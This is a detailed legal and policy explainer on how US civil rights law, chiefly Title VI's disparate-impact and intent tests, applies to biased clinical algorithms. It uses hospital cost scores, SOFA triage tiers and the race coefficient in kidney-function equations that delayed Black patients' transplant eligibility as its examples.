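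An assessor should therefore calculate the rates at each stage: who scored above the cut-off, whom doctors added or removed, who received an offer, and who accepted. Suppose the score selects 500 patients, 80 of them Black, and doctors then replace 30 of the Black patients with white patients. An assessor who measured only the score would miss the doctors' part in the final gap, and one who measured only enrollment would attribute that part to the software. Overrides also leave better evidence of intent than a formula does, because a named person made each one and may have written down a reason.

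## Testing the hospital's justification and the alternatives

Once OCR had shown a racial gap under HHS's old effects test, it had to consider the hospital's justification and then any less discriminatory alternative. OCR stopped applying these two steps in July 2026, but some state agencies and courts still use similar reasoning. A hospital can also use the steps to decide whether to keep a score.

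### How the two steps worked

The Congressional Research Service illustrates the steps with a height requirement for stockroom workers. The employer might justify the requirement by showing that workers have to reach the top shelves. The rejected applicants could still win by pointing out that the employer could buy step stools.

The first step tests whether the hospital has what lawyers call a substantial legitimate justification. In its manual, the Justice Department told investigators to look at the recipient's goal and then at the link between the goal and the method. The goal had to be legitimate, important and integral to the recipient's mission. Hospitals could usually meet this requirement, since treating the sickest patients, saving lives in a shortage and staying solvent would all qualify.

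Justifying a practice required evidence that it served its stated goal. In 2013 the Federal Highway Administration investigated Beavercreek, Ohio, which had refused to approve three bus stops that would have given minority residents access to a mall and a medical center. The city argued that the stops needed police call boxes and video surveillance. The agency accepted public safety as an important goal but found no evidence that comparable stops without this equipment were dangerous. A hospital that used predicted cost to find sick patients would likewise have needed evidence that high predicted cost goes with serious illness in both Black and white patients.

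Arguments about expense often failed for the same reason. In the *Sandoval* litigation, Alabama cited its budget as one reason for offering its driver's exam only in English. The trial judge found that the agency could afford language help out of a $50 million budget and had once given the exam in fourteen languages without administrative difficulty.

Complying with other rules was not much of a justification either. In 2001 a federal judge in New Jersey held that the state could not justify a pollution permit merely by showing that the plant met the national air quality standard. A higher court reversed the decision on other grounds. By the judge's reasoning, a hospital could not have justified using an algorithm merely by citing a vendor's accuracy report or a regulator's clearance of the software.

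In a 1985 case about an employment test, a federal appeals court reasoned that the greater a test's adverse impact, the more closely its scores must correlate with performance. By that reasoning, an algorithm that predicts weakly might be good enough if it causes a small gap between groups but not if it causes a large one.

At the second step, the less discriminatory alternative had to be specific. When New York City sold community gardens for housing, the gardens' defenders proposed building on other vacant lots. They lost because they had not shown that the city owned those lots or that anyone could build on them.

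Two older cases about funding formulas are closer to algorithms. In one, plaintiffs wanted New York to distribute school money by enrollment instead of attendance, and the court refused because an enrollment formula did not meet the objectives of the attendance formula. In *Meek v. Martinez* (1987), plaintiffs challenging Florida's formula for funding services to older people showed that less discriminatory formulas were readily available and practical.

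An alternative could also keep the existing method and add a step, such as a doctor's review of patients with short billing histories. Agencies called this mitigation, and it was a common way to settle a complaint.

### Who had to prove what

In a lawsuit, the plaintiffs first had to prove the disparity. The defendant then had to justify its practice. If the defendant succeeded, the plaintiffs had to prove that a less discriminatory alternative existed.

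Courts disagreed about how much the defendant had to do at the middle step. Some required only evidence of a good reason and left plaintiffs to persuade the judge that the reason was inadequate. Others made the defendant prove its justification, so it lost if the evidence was evenly balanced. Congress settled the question for employment cases in 1991 by putting the burden of proof on the employer, but it has never done so for Title VI.

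An agency investigation had no such exchange of burdens. The agency gathered the evidence itself and had to establish the violation. Under Environmental Protection Agency guidance, complainants did not have to prove their allegations or suggest alternatives. This mattered to patients because someone passed over by a risk score usually does not know the score exists and cannot train a better one. OCR could demand the hospital's data and test other labels itself, or ask the hospital to test them.

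### What is left of the test

The Justice Department took its Title VI manual off its website in March 2025, according to Harvard Law School's *DOJ Narrowed Title VI Enforcement and Limited Access to Title VI Resources* (2025). A month earlier, Attorney General Pam Bondi had told the department to issue new guidance narrowing the use of disparate-impact theories. No revised manual seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but the department does not appear to have formally withdrawn the old one. Its page for one chapter, *Department of Justice Role Under Title VI*, still turns up in searches. The manual remains a useful record of how courts and agencies reasoned, but its chapter on disparate impact is not a reliable guide to current policy.

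This reasoning still applies in several areas of law. Hartz and colleagues point to employment law, where Congress has written disparate impact into the statute, and to state and local law. A state agency that finds a racial gap in a hospital's score may therefore ask about the hospital's justification and the alternatives, though the details vary by state. The Hill-Burton admission rule also accepts mitigation. In disability cases, courts ask whether the hospital could reasonably have changed its method.

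The two steps also matter indirectly in cases of intentional discrimination. If a hospital's own records contradict its stated reason, OCR may suspect that the reason is a pretext for discrimination.

### Three health cases

Courts applied the Title VI effects test to health care in only a few well-known cases. The three below show what judges accepted as a justification.

#### Moving a hospital to the suburbs

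The Wilmington Medical Center in Delaware had 1,104 of the 1,471 nonprofit acute care beds in its county, spread over three aging downtown buildings. The buildings did not meet state licensing law, the surgical training program was on probation, and the center risked losing the accreditation on which its Medicare and Medicaid income depended. It also provided about $8 million of free care a year and needed paying patients, who were moving to the suburbs. Under Plan Omega, the center would close two buildings, keep 250 beds in the third and put 780 in a new hospital about nine miles southwest. Groups representing minority, disabled and older residents sued to stop the plan.

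In *NAACP v. Medical Center, Inc.* (1981), the Third Circuit applied the effects test. The court doubted that a nine-mile trip was enough harm, but assumed that it was and considered the center's justification. The center won because it had real needs and had studied about 50 plans. The trial judge had examined six alternatives in detail, including the plaintiffs' proposal to put 800 beds downtown and 200 in the suburbs. He found that proposal prohibitively expensive. The center had also agreed with the federal health department to run a shuttle bus between the two sites and renovate the downtown building.

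The Third Circuit also held that the burden of persuasion stayed with the plaintiffs throughout. It reasoned that a defendant accused of deliberate discrimination has only to produce evidence of an acceptable reason, and that it would be odd to ask more of one whose policy was neutral. The point about consistency is fair, but it overlooks that plaintiffs need the hospital's data to prove that a better algorithm exists.

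Under this decision, a hospital could defend a score on cost grounds if it could not afford the alternatives. It would want a record of the options it had considered and rejected, like the one in Wilmington. Most hospitals that buy a risk score have no such record, and retraining a score on a different label costs very little compared with building a hospital.

#### Closing a hospital in Harlem

New York City decided in 1979 to close Sydenham, one of its 17 municipal hospitals, under a plan it expected to save $30 million in one year. About 98 percent of Sydenham's patients were Black or Hispanic, compared with 66 percent across the municipal system. In *Bryan v. Koch* (1980), the Second Circuit thought this disparity was large enough to require a justification, and refused to accept the savings alone as one. Closing any hospital would have saved money, so the city had to justify choosing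 Sydenham.

The city justified closing Sydenham by comparing all its hospitals on size, access to alternatives, quality and finances. Sydenham was the smallest of the 13 that provided acute care, with an average of 93 inpatients a day. Its 1925 building was obsolete, the hospital lost more per Medicaid patient than any other, and another municipal hospital was within 30 minutes. The court therefore refused to block the closure.

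The plaintiffs had argued that the city could save as much by merging hospitals, expanding Sydenham's services or collecting more from Medicaid. The judges declined to consider these alternatives because doing so would have put them in charge of the city's health policy. They considered only the closure of a different hospital, but left room for an exception if another arrangement had obvious advantages. One judge wrote separately that the Second Circuit should have asked whether the city had carried its burden of justifying the closure.

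The case is bad for a hospital that defends its algorithm by citing its budget. A shortage of nurses justifies having only 500 places, but it doesn't explain why the hospital fills them by predicted cost. The limit on alternatives would hurt a complainant who wanted the hospital to hire more nurses and double the program, but not one who proposed filling the same 500 places by predicting something other than cost. The judges contrasted hospital closures with employment tests, where one selection device is compared with another, and an algorithm is a selection device.

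#### Medicaid beds in Tennessee

Tennessee let nursing homes decide how many of their beds to make available to Medicaid patients. Many limited those beds because private patients paid more. Mildred Linton, who had rheumatoid arthritis, faced a forced move from her nursing home when the state lowered the level of care it would pay for. Belle Carney, an 89-year-old Black woman with Alzheimer's disease, went from one unsuitable placement to another until she needed emergency hospital care.

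In *Linton Ex Rel. Arnold v. Carney Ex Rel. Kimble* (1990), a federal district judge in Tennessee found that Black people made up 39.4 percent of the state's Medicaid population but only 15.4 percent of the Medicaid patients who had obtained nursing home care. The state attributed the difference to patients' preferences, citing reliance on extended family, lack of transportation and fear of institutions. The judge put the burden of proof on the state, held that this explanation was not a sufficient justification, and ordered the state to draw up a plan to fix the disparity.

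He discusses the justification in only a few sentences, but the result makes sense. The state had offered reasons why Black patients might use fewer nursing homes, but none for letting homes restrict their Medicaid beds. Hospitals may make the same mistake with risk scores. They may say that Black patients cost less because they use less care. That may well be true, and it explains why a cost score ranks them lower, but it doesn't justify choosing cost as the label.

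*Linton* is a weak precedent on Title VI because the appeals court neither approved nor rejected the trial judge's view of that law. In *Linton v. Commissioner of Health and Environment* (1995), the Sixth Circuit upheld the remedy because Tennessee had violated the Medicaid statute, according to ElderLawAnswers' summary of the case. Mohapatra and Wiley (2022) describe the court as having sidestepped the discrimination question.

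### Triage when there are too few ventilators

The two steps are hardest to apply to triage, because the goal is to save lives and the hospital cannot treat everyone. When patients outnumber ventilators or intensive care beds, states and hospitals can adopt crisis standards of care, emergency rules for deciding who goes first. Most American plans assign priority tiers by SOFA score, putting patients with low scores first because low scores predict survival. As a shortage worsens, hospitals go from treating all but the bottom tier to treating only the top tier.

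Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, examined three systems that other hospitals and states had copied widely:

| System | First priority | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developed in Pennsylvania | 0–5 points | 6–8 | 9–11 | 12 or more |
| Developed in New York | 0–7 | 8–11 | 12 or more | None |
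| Developed in Maryland | 0–8 | 9–11 | 12–14 | 15 or more |

The Pennsylvania and Maryland systems also lowered the priority of patients with serious long-term illnesses.

A single SOFA point can change a patient's tier. A patient with pneumonia might have five points for the lungs, blood pressure and clotting, which puts the patient in the first priority tier in the Pennsylvania system. If that patient has had a creatinine level of 1.3 for years, SOFA adds a kidney point, and the patient drops to the second tier. Black patients tend to have higher creatinine than white patients with the same kidney function, so they are more likely to get that point without being any less likely to survive.

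#### Whether the score predicts equally well

Miller and colleagues used records of 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015, 16,688 by Black patients and 95,197 by white patients. The median score was 4 in both groups. In the top tier of the Pennsylvania system, 2.7 percent of the Black patients died in the hospital, compared with 3.8 percent of the white patients. The gap was also 1.1 percentage points in the top tier of the other two systems. Black patients had 9 percent lower odds of dying than white patients with the same kidney points, but 9 percent higher odds than white patients with the same clotting points.

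The Black patients were about eight years younger on average, which probably explains part of the difference. Adjusting for age, other illnesses and diagnosis reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. The reason for the error hardly matters for triage, because a triage team ranks patients by their points and makes no such adjustment. A Black patient who loses priority because of a score just above the cut-off may be as likely to survive as a white patient whose score is just below it.

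*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found a similar result for SOFA, with fewer deaths among African American patients than among white patients in many score bands. According to *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems*, the first study covered 166,751 patients. The first study is not fully independent confirmation, because Miller and colleagues also used one of its two databases.

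*Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* examined 2,320 patients in the Yale New Haven system in 2020 and found that Black patients were more likely than white patients to score 6 or above, the score at which the Pennsylvania system lowers a patient's priority. This is weaker evidence of bias because the Black patients may have been sicker when they arrived. Calibration studies address this by comparing scores with deaths.

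*Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) is more useful on triage because it studied only patients who needed life support. The sample included 7,660 adults admitted to 22 Midwestern hospitals between March 2020 and March 2022, selected so that 90 percent of admissions were positive for COVID-19, to imitate a surge. The researchers built their models on data from 12 Chicago-area hospitals and tested them at ten around St. Louis. None of the hospitals ran out of ventilators.

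One measure of how well a score ranks patients is the chance that it gives a higher value to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In St. Louis, SOFA got 0.54, and SOFA divided into the New York tiers got 0.51. SOFA does much better among all intensive care patients, because it easily separates people who are recovering from surgery from people whose organs are failing. The patients in a triage line are all very ill, and SOFA barely predicts which of them will die.

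SOFA's errors in St. Louis also differed by race. After adjustment to the local death rate, SOFA predicted that 13.6 percent of Black patients' episodes of life support would end in death, and 12.0 percent did. For white patients, it predicted 13.7 percent, and 14.5 percent did. The largest error was for Hispanic patients, with 13.2 percent predicted and 8.9 percent observed, but there were only 58 of them.

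#### Proposed changes and their cost in accuracy

Hermsen and colleagues propose adding age. Their score is SOFA plus 0.26 points for each year over 18, so a 70-year-old starts with 13.5 points and a 30-year-old with about 3. In St. Louis the ranking measure rose from 0.54 to 0.62, so adding age did not make the score less accurate. (The paper's abstract gives 0.66, which is the Chicago figure.) The change reduced the racial error only slightly, with predicted deaths among Black patients falling from 13.6 to 13.4 percent. In Chicago, where 20.5 percent died, the prediction fell from 23.6 to 22.7 percent.

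The drawback of counting age is that older patients get lower priority. The practice is probably lawful under the Age Discrimination Act if age predicts survival, but advocates for disabled and older people have opposed it, and Hermsen and colleagues report that many states removed age from their plans because of OCR's guidance.

A hospital could also remove or cap the kidney points. Miller and colleagues' results suggest that this would shrink the error against Black patients, but the hospital would need to test it. Kidney failure predicts death, so the score would probably become less accurate. The clotting error would remain and could bias the total score in the other direction.

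*Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* found that SOFA-2, a new version of the score, ranked patients about equally well in every documented racial group, with only modest differences in calibration. However, 14.3 percent of the patients had no recorded race. Their death rate was 14.1 percent, nearly twice the overall rate, and SOFA-2 predicted too few deaths among them.

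Miller and colleagues also tried raising the cut-offs for Black patients until death rates matched those of white patients, to count how many people the error affected. Hospitals could not lawfully use separate cut-offs by race.

#### OCR's guidance

OCR's work on triage plans during the pandemic mostly concerned disability and age. It negotiated changes with several states, including Utah, which agreed that hospitals might have to adjust SOFA for patients whose disabilities raised their usual scores. On race, OCR issued a Title VI bulletin in July 2020 that told recipients to make sure minority patients were not denied intensive care when similarly situated patients of other races received it. The bulletin did not explain how to check a triage score for racial error. Its warning against treating similar patients differently because of race still holds, but HHS has removed the basis for any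 part that relied on the effects test.

#### How a triage score would have fared

Saving the most lives is plainly a legitimate and important goal for a hospital. A hospital with a SOFA plan would have had more trouble showing that the plan served that goal. If New York's tiers predict survival little better than chance among patients who need life support, they can hardly justify much of a racial gap. The hospital could reply that it was following its state's plan, but following another rule did not excuse a recipient of federal funds, and the state agency that wrote the plan would usually have been a recipient too.

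SOFA plus age would have been a serious alternative, since it predicts better than SOFA alone and has a slightly smaller racial error. But OCR could not easily have demanded a score that it had discouraged because it used age. Any complaint would also have had to account for the fact that a hospital has only days to choose a method during a surge, so an alternative that needs new data might not have been available to it. Lack of time is a much weaker excuse for a plan that has existed since 2020.

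### The nurse program with a new label

The hypothetical hospital is easier to judge because it faces no emergency and has time to test alternatives. It scored 8,000 white and 2,000 Black patients by predicted cost and used the scores to fill 500 places. It now retrains the score to predict illness from the same inputs, still excluding race, and applies a single cut-off to everyone. Obermeyer and colleagues found that a similar change nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. The table compares the two scores.

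| | Cost score | Illness score |
|---|---|---|
| White patients enrolled, of 8,000 | 440 (5.5%) | 360 (4.5%) |
| Black patients enrolled, of 2,000 | 60 (3.0%) | 140 (7.0%) |
| White patients with four or more conditions enrolled, of 800 | 320 (40%) | 280 (35%) |
| Black patients with four or more conditions enrolled, of 300 | 45 (15%) | 105 (35%) |
| All patients with four or more conditions enrolled, of 1,100 | 365 | 385 |
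| Enrollees' share of all patients' spending next year | 22% | 20% |

If the hospital's aim is to help its sickest patients, the cost score does serve that aim to some extent. Patients with four or more conditions are 11 percent of those scored but 73 percent of those the cost score enrolls. A judge might well have accepted that as a sufficient link to the goal. The hospital would then have lost because it had an alternative, the illness score, which reaches 20 more chronically ill patients with the same number of nurses and removes the gap between Black and white patients who have four or more conditions.

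The hospital has a better argument if its aim is to reduce spending. Patients enrolled using the illness score account for 20 percent of next year's costs instead of 22 percent, so the nurses have about 9 percent less spending to work on. If all 10,000 patients cost $100 million, that is $20 million instead of $22 million. The result then depends largely on how effective an alternative had to be. The Justice Department told investigators to look for one that was "comparably effective," and the illness score could meet that standard. In a 2009 case about transit funding, a federal judge in California looked for alternatives that were "equally effective," and the hospital would probably win under that standard.

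Even so, the 2 points may not be the right number. The hospital saves money only if the nurses prevent something expensive. They might keep a patient with heart failure out of the emergency room, but they won't lower the price of cancer drugs. If the nurses can cut their patients' costs by 5 percent, the difference in savings between the scores is $100,000 a year. If the extra $2 million is mostly cancer drugs, there may be no difference at all. The hospital should therefore compare avoidable costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found almost no loss on that measure when they predicted illness.

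The aim the hospital gives for the program must be its real one. The hospital won a grant for 200 of these places, and its application should record what it promised to do with the money. If it promised better care for people with several chronic illnesses, it can't convincingly claim after a complaint that the program was meant to save money. Board minutes, the contract with the vendor and the leaflet given to patients may also show the program's original aim. An assessor should collect these documents before asking the hospital's lawyers for its justification.

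The new score enrolls 35 percent of chronically ill patients in each group, but it looks discriminatory if the assessor checks only selection rates. It selects 4.5 percent of white patients and 7.0 percent of Black patients. The ratio of 0.64 fails the four-fifths rule, this time to the disadvantage of white patients, and the gap is again about 4.6 standard errors. Black patients are selected at a higher rate because a larger share of them are chronically ill.

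The assessor should still check the healthier patients. The new score enrolls 35 of the 1,700 Black patients with three or fewer conditions (2.1 percent) and 80 of the 7,200 white patients (1.1 percent), a gap of about 3 standard errors. The most likely explanation is that Black patients in this group more often have three conditions and less often have none. If the gap remained among patients with exactly three conditions and similar test results, the illness score would have its own problem, and a white patient who was not enrolled could reasonably ask the hospital why.

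OCR can no longer press this hospital to change its label without finding intentional discrimination. The hospital can still choose to change the label, and it should record that it did so because the new score identifies more of the people the program is meant for.

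## Proving intentional discrimination

The July 2026 rule left the ban on intentional discrimination in place, and OCR, the Justice Department and patients can all still enforce it. A hospital can violate the ban by using a formula that takes race as an input, by choosing a neutral input because it tracks race, or by continuing to use a tool after learning that it is biased. The last is the hardest to prove.

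Intent does not mean hostility here. A hospital can discriminate intentionally even if everyone involved meant well.

### Race as an input

If a formula gives a Black patient and a white patient different results from the same test values, an investigator needs only the formula and a record that the hospital or its laboratory used it to prove that the hospital treats patients differently by race. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred women who could have children from jobs that exposed them to lead. The Supreme Court held that the company's protective motive did not make its openly sex-based policy neutral. That was an employment case, but courts treat explicit racial classifications in much the same way.

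The hospital's remaining defense is to satisfy strict scrutiny by showing that it had a compelling reason to use race and could not have met the need without doing so.

Many medical formulas are open to this kind of challenge. *Is the patient Black?* (Durham, 2025) lists 42 risk calculators, 15 medications, five medical devices, five laboratory results and one therapy recommendation that still involved race or ethnicity in March 2025. One common lung test on the list lowers the expected lung capacity of Black patients by 10 to 15 percent, so a damaged lung can look normal. David Jones, a Harvard professor who studies these tools, told Durham that many of their makers were trying to help Black patients. Even if he is right, strict scrutiny applies to well-meant classifications too.

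### How the kidney coefficient delayed transplants

The best-documented example is the race coefficient in the equations for estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function. WHYY, a Philadelphia public radio station, traces the adjustment to a 1999 equation that relied on studies with few Black patients and a mistaken theory about creatinine. Researchers had attributed higher creatinine levels in Black patients to greater muscle mass. A short version of that equation multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.21, and its 2009 successor multiplied it by 1.159.

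For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, the 2009 equation is:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age (× 1.159 if Black)

A 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 has an estimated kidney function (eGFR) of 18.6 if he is white and 21.5 if he is Black. Only the white man is below 20, the threshold for earning transplant waiting time. A white man of that age falls below the threshold when his creatinine reaches about 3.4, and a Black man when it reaches about 3.8.

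The length of the delay depends on how fast the kidneys are failing:

Delay in years = 20 × (1 − 1 ÷ coefficient) ÷ points lost per year

With the 2009 coefficient, a Black patient had to lose another 2.7 points after a white patient would have qualified, and with the older coefficient, another 3.5 points. A Black patient losing 2 points a year therefore waited an extra 1.4 or 1.7 years, and for one losing 1 point a year the extra wait was twice as long. Waiting time is the main factor in a patient's rank when a kidney becomes available.

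Dexter Welch, a Black patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, had a test in September 2011 that gave 23 with the coefficient and 19 without it, according to the ruling in *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (FindLaw). Vanderbilt did not begin registering him for a transplant until July 2019. The network dated his waiting time from April 24, 2018, when he had started dialysis. In late 2023 it credited him with another 2,417 days, exactly the time between the 2011 test and the start of dialysis. The credit came too late to help him, because Vanderbilt had made him inactive on the list in October 2022 when his health declined.

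The credit assumes that Vanderbilt would have registered Welch as soon as he qualified. But patients who are not on dialysis earn waiting time only once a hospital registers them, and his adjusted score had probably fallen to 20 some time before 2018 without anyone registering him. The coefficient may therefore explain only part of the 6.6 years, and in a lawsuit the patient has to prove that the discrimination caused the loss.

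### The ban and the corrections

The board of the national transplant network voted unanimously on June 27, 2022 to require race-neutral calculations, the law firm Baker Donelson reported, and the requirement took effect a month later. Some hospitals had acted years earlier, including Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, which dropped the race coefficient in 2017.

In January 2023 the network gave transplant programs a year to find the Black candidates on their lists who had lost waiting time, and ordered them to do so. For each candidate, the program needed a record of a result that was above 20 with the race coefficient but would have been 20 or below without it. Staff often worked evenings and weekends looking for old laboratory reports, according to WHYY.

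Programs had made 14,849 corrections by mid-January 2024. Epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026), which summarizes a *JAMA Internal Medicine* study of more than 181,000 adults, gives what appears to be the latest published count. By June 2025, more than 21,000 candidates had received extra time, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The study linked the policy to 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The study was not randomized, so other changes in those years may account for some of the increase.

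Durham reports that doctors at two Thomas Jefferson University hospitals in Philadelphia corrected the records of 405 patients, and that 122 of those patients have had transplants sooner as a result. The corrections did not help people who died before anyone looked for their records, and nobody has counted those people.

### The lawsuits

At least ten people have sued the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) since 2023, according to Word In Black (2026). UNOS is the nonprofit that has long managed the transplant list under a federal contract.

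Anthony Randall was the first of the plaintiffs whose cases drew wide attention. He had been accumulating waiting time since January 2018. In December 2022, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles called him in for a kidney. He waited 17 hours, ready for surgery, before learning that he was the alternate and the kidney had gone to someone else. His waiting time had still not been corrected. He sued in April 2023 and received a kidney while the case was pending.

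In *Anthony Randall v. United Network for Organ Sharing and Cedars-Sinai Medical Center* (2024), Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong of the federal district court for central California ruled on the first motions and let the Title VI claim against UNOS go ahead. Randall had not made a Title VI claim against Cedars-Sinai, which faces claims under California civil rights law and for breach of a duty of trust. He could still seek damages, but he could no longer seek an order to stop the practice because he had received his transplant.

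UNOS argued that it had never encouraged the coefficient and that its policy merely failed to forbid it. The judge found it plausible that the policy had allowed and encouraged the coefficient, because a 2022 policy change banned it. That was enough at a stage when she had to accept Randall's account of the facts. UNOS is still making the argument. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports that UNOS asked to end a proposed class action on the ground that its policy was "silent" about how hospitals calculated the scores.

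*Randall* had no reported final outcome as of early December 2026. In February the judge was considering whether Randall could represent other patients in a class action, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026).

Welch's case went further. In February 2025 the federal district court in Nashville ruled for UNOS on Title VI, holding that it did not receive federal financial assistance because the government was paying it for a service. The Title VI claim against the hospital, Vanderbilt, remained because the judge found real factual disputes over whether it had discriminated intentionally or been deliberately indifferent, according to Midpage's summary, *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (2025).

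Other courts may disagree about UNOS. In February 2026, a federal judge in Georgia let a Black veteran's Title VI suit against it proceed (Caulder, 2026, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*). But a patient with this kind of claim would be safer suing the hospital, because there is no serious dispute that Title VI covers hospitals that take Medicare money.

### Whether the coefficient could pass strict scrutiny

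*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Supreme Court applied the constitutional standard to Harvard, a private university, through Title VI, so a private hospital has to meet the same standard as a public one. Justices Gorsuch and Thomas read Title VI more strictly, as a flat ban on treating people differently by race, which would leave a hospital no chance to justify a race coefficient.

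The majority thought that Harvard's goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to measure. A hospital is better off on this point, because doctors can measure kidney filtration directly by injecting a tracer and timing how fast it leaves the blood. The Court also criticized Harvard's racial categories as crude. The kidney equation's categories were cruder, since it had only "Black" and "not Black" and, as UNOS itself pointed out in 2022, nothing for a patient of mixed ancestry. The Court also held that race may never count against anyone, and the coefficient put Black patients further back in line for scarce kidneys.

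The hospital's best argument is accuracy. When researchers rebuilt the 2009 equation in 2021, they found that simply deleting the race term made it underestimate Black patients' filtration by a median of 7.1 points. An underestimate can harm patients because doctors use the figure to set drug doses and may withhold a drug that a patient's kidneys could handle. The version with race overestimated Black patients' filtration by 3.7 points, and the new equation without race underestimated it by 3.6. A formula that used both creatinine and cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle, was more accurate than the new creatinine equation and had smaller differences between racial groups.

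With those options available, a hospital could not plausibly show that it needs race to decide who joins a transplant list, and a court would almost certainly reject the coefficient today. Hospitals had a better argument before 2021, because the replacement did not yet exist and national clinical guidelines recommended the race-based equations, as Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* notes. Even then, a hospital could have measured filtration directly in the few Black patients whose estimates were just above 20.

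### A neutral input chosen as a stand-in for race

Suppose a hospital's risk score ignores race but subtracts points for certain ZIP codes. If a manager added the ZIP codes to keep places away from a mostly Black neighborhood, the hospital has discriminated just as if it had used race. If the vendor's software picked them because they help predict cost, nobody chose them for their link to race, and the same formula is lawful under Title VI, however large the racial gap. An investigator therefore has to find out why the score includes the ZIP codes.

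The usual method comes from *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for low- and moderate-income housing that the developer expected to be racially mixed. The Supreme Court held that the refusal's heavier effect on minority families was not enough, and listed the kinds of evidence that can reveal a discriminatory purpose:

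- how much more heavily the decision falls on one race
- the historical background, especially earlier official acts of discrimination
- the events that led up to the decision
- departures from the usual procedure, or from the standards normally applied
- what the decision-makers said or wrote at the time

The village won because it had zoned the area for single-family homes since 1959 and had handled the request in the normal way. A plaintiff must prove that race was a motivating factor in a decision, but not that it was the only or main one. The defendant can then try to prove that it would have made the same decision anyway.

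For an algorithm, the useful files are the vendor's record of changes, the emails from the weeks when ZIP codes first appeared as an input, and any test of the score without them. The investigator can also rerun the score without the ZIP codes. If it predicts just as well, the hospital needs a reason other than accuracy for including them.

According to Pillsbury, Attorney General Pam Bondi's guidance of July 29, 2025 treats a neutral criterion as an unlawful proxy if an organization selects it because it correlates with or substitutes for a protected characteristic, or applies it with the intent to advantage or disadvantage people based on such a characteristic. The guidance is advice, not a regulation. Both conditions depend on purpose, so a developer who includes ZIP code because it predicts hospital stays does not meet either one, even if the developer knows that ZIP code correlates with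 race.

The guidance was aimed mainly at diversity programs. The government now has the same difficulty as patients because, as Dorsey & Whitney points out, the Justice Department gave up the effects rule and must prove intent even when it argues that a criterion is a proxy.

### Keeping a tool that the hospital knows is biased

*Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) is the main obstacle to these cases. Massachusetts gave military veterans absolute preference for many state jobs, and more than 98 percent of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney did well on the civil service exams but repeatedly lost jobs to veterans with lower scores. The legislators must have known that the law would exclude women, but the Supreme Court upheld it because a plaintiff has to show that the state acted at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

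A hospital that keeps predicting cost because the software is already installed, and accepts that sick Black patients will lose places, is acting in spite of the harm. If it keeps predicting cost because managers prefer the resulting mix of patients, it is acting because of the harm, even though the score and the gap may be identical. In *Feeney*, the Court accepted that an inevitable harm can support a strong inference that somebody wanted it, but warned that an inference is not proof.

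Patients can sometimes prove intentional discrimination in another way, by showing deliberate indifference. In *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999), a fifth-grade girl complained for months that a classmate was sexually harassing her. The Supreme Court held that a school board can be liable if it knows of such harassment and its response is clearly unreasonable. Courts have applied this standard to Title VI, so a hospital may be liable for ignoring discrimination it knows about, even if it did not start it.

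But the hospital has to know about an act of discrimination, and after *Sandoval* an unintended gap is not discrimination under the statute. The theory therefore works much better for the kidney coefficient than for a cost score. The coefficient applied only to Black patients, and a medical journal article had questioned it in 2011. The judge in *Welch* quoted *Feeney* but readily found that the complaint met the standard, because Welch alleged that the hospital and UNOS knew they were adjusting Black patients' scores. A patient who could show only that the hospital knew of a statistical gap would have a much weaker case.

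But if the hospital learns that a program manager is causing the gap by routinely moving Black patients down the list, and it does nothing, it has ignored a known act of intentional discrimination.

### Race used to help a group

The same tests apply when a hospital uses race to help a group that has had worse care. When COVID-19 treatments were scarce in the winter of 2021–22, New York State told doctors to treat being nonwhite or Hispanic as a risk factor when deciding who should get them first. SSM Health, a Catholic hospital system based in St. Louis, had used a calculator that gave nonwhite patients 7 of the 20 points they needed for an antibody infusion. SSM stopped using race after the calculator drew criticism.

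These rules responded to a real disparity, since Black and Hispanic Americans were dying of COVID-19 at higher rates than white Americans of the same age. But the rules used race as a proxy for things a hospital could ask about, such as chronic illness, crowded housing and lack of a regular doctor. Using race would also have given the points to a healthy Black surgeon and withheld them from a sick white janitor. Federal courts dismissed challenges to the New York rule because the plaintiffs had not shown that it had kept them from getting treatment. The Supreme Court declined to review the dismissals in June 2023, but Justice Alito wrote that a similar case in the future would deserve prompt review. Courts would very probably strike down a similar rule now.

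The administration is applying the same view to transplants. In June 2026, CMS published a rule for a program meant to increase kidney transplants at selected hospitals. *Trump Admin Ends Biden's Organ-Transplant-By-Race Policy* (2026), an article in the conservative magazine The Federalist, reports that CMS removed a requirement for the hospitals to consider race and ethnicity. The headline implies that the old rule allocated kidneys by race, which is a partisan description and not a reliable summary of the rule.

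The waiting-time corrections are easier to defend, although only Black candidates could receive them and moving one candidate up a list moves others down. *Students for Fair Admissions* left room for remedies for specific, identified discrimination that violated the law. The network returned time only where a patient's own records showed that the coefficient had taken it away, and the relevant question was whether the laboratory had adjusted the patient's result. A white patient whom a clerk had wrongly recorded as Black would have lost time the same way, and a program that refused to correct that record would be hard to defend.

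#### Design choices that narrow a gap

A hospital's legal risk after learning of a gap depends heavily on how it responds. Using separate cut-offs by race is an explicit racial classification, but using a new label with one cut-off for everybody is not, even if the hospital knows that more Black patients will qualify.

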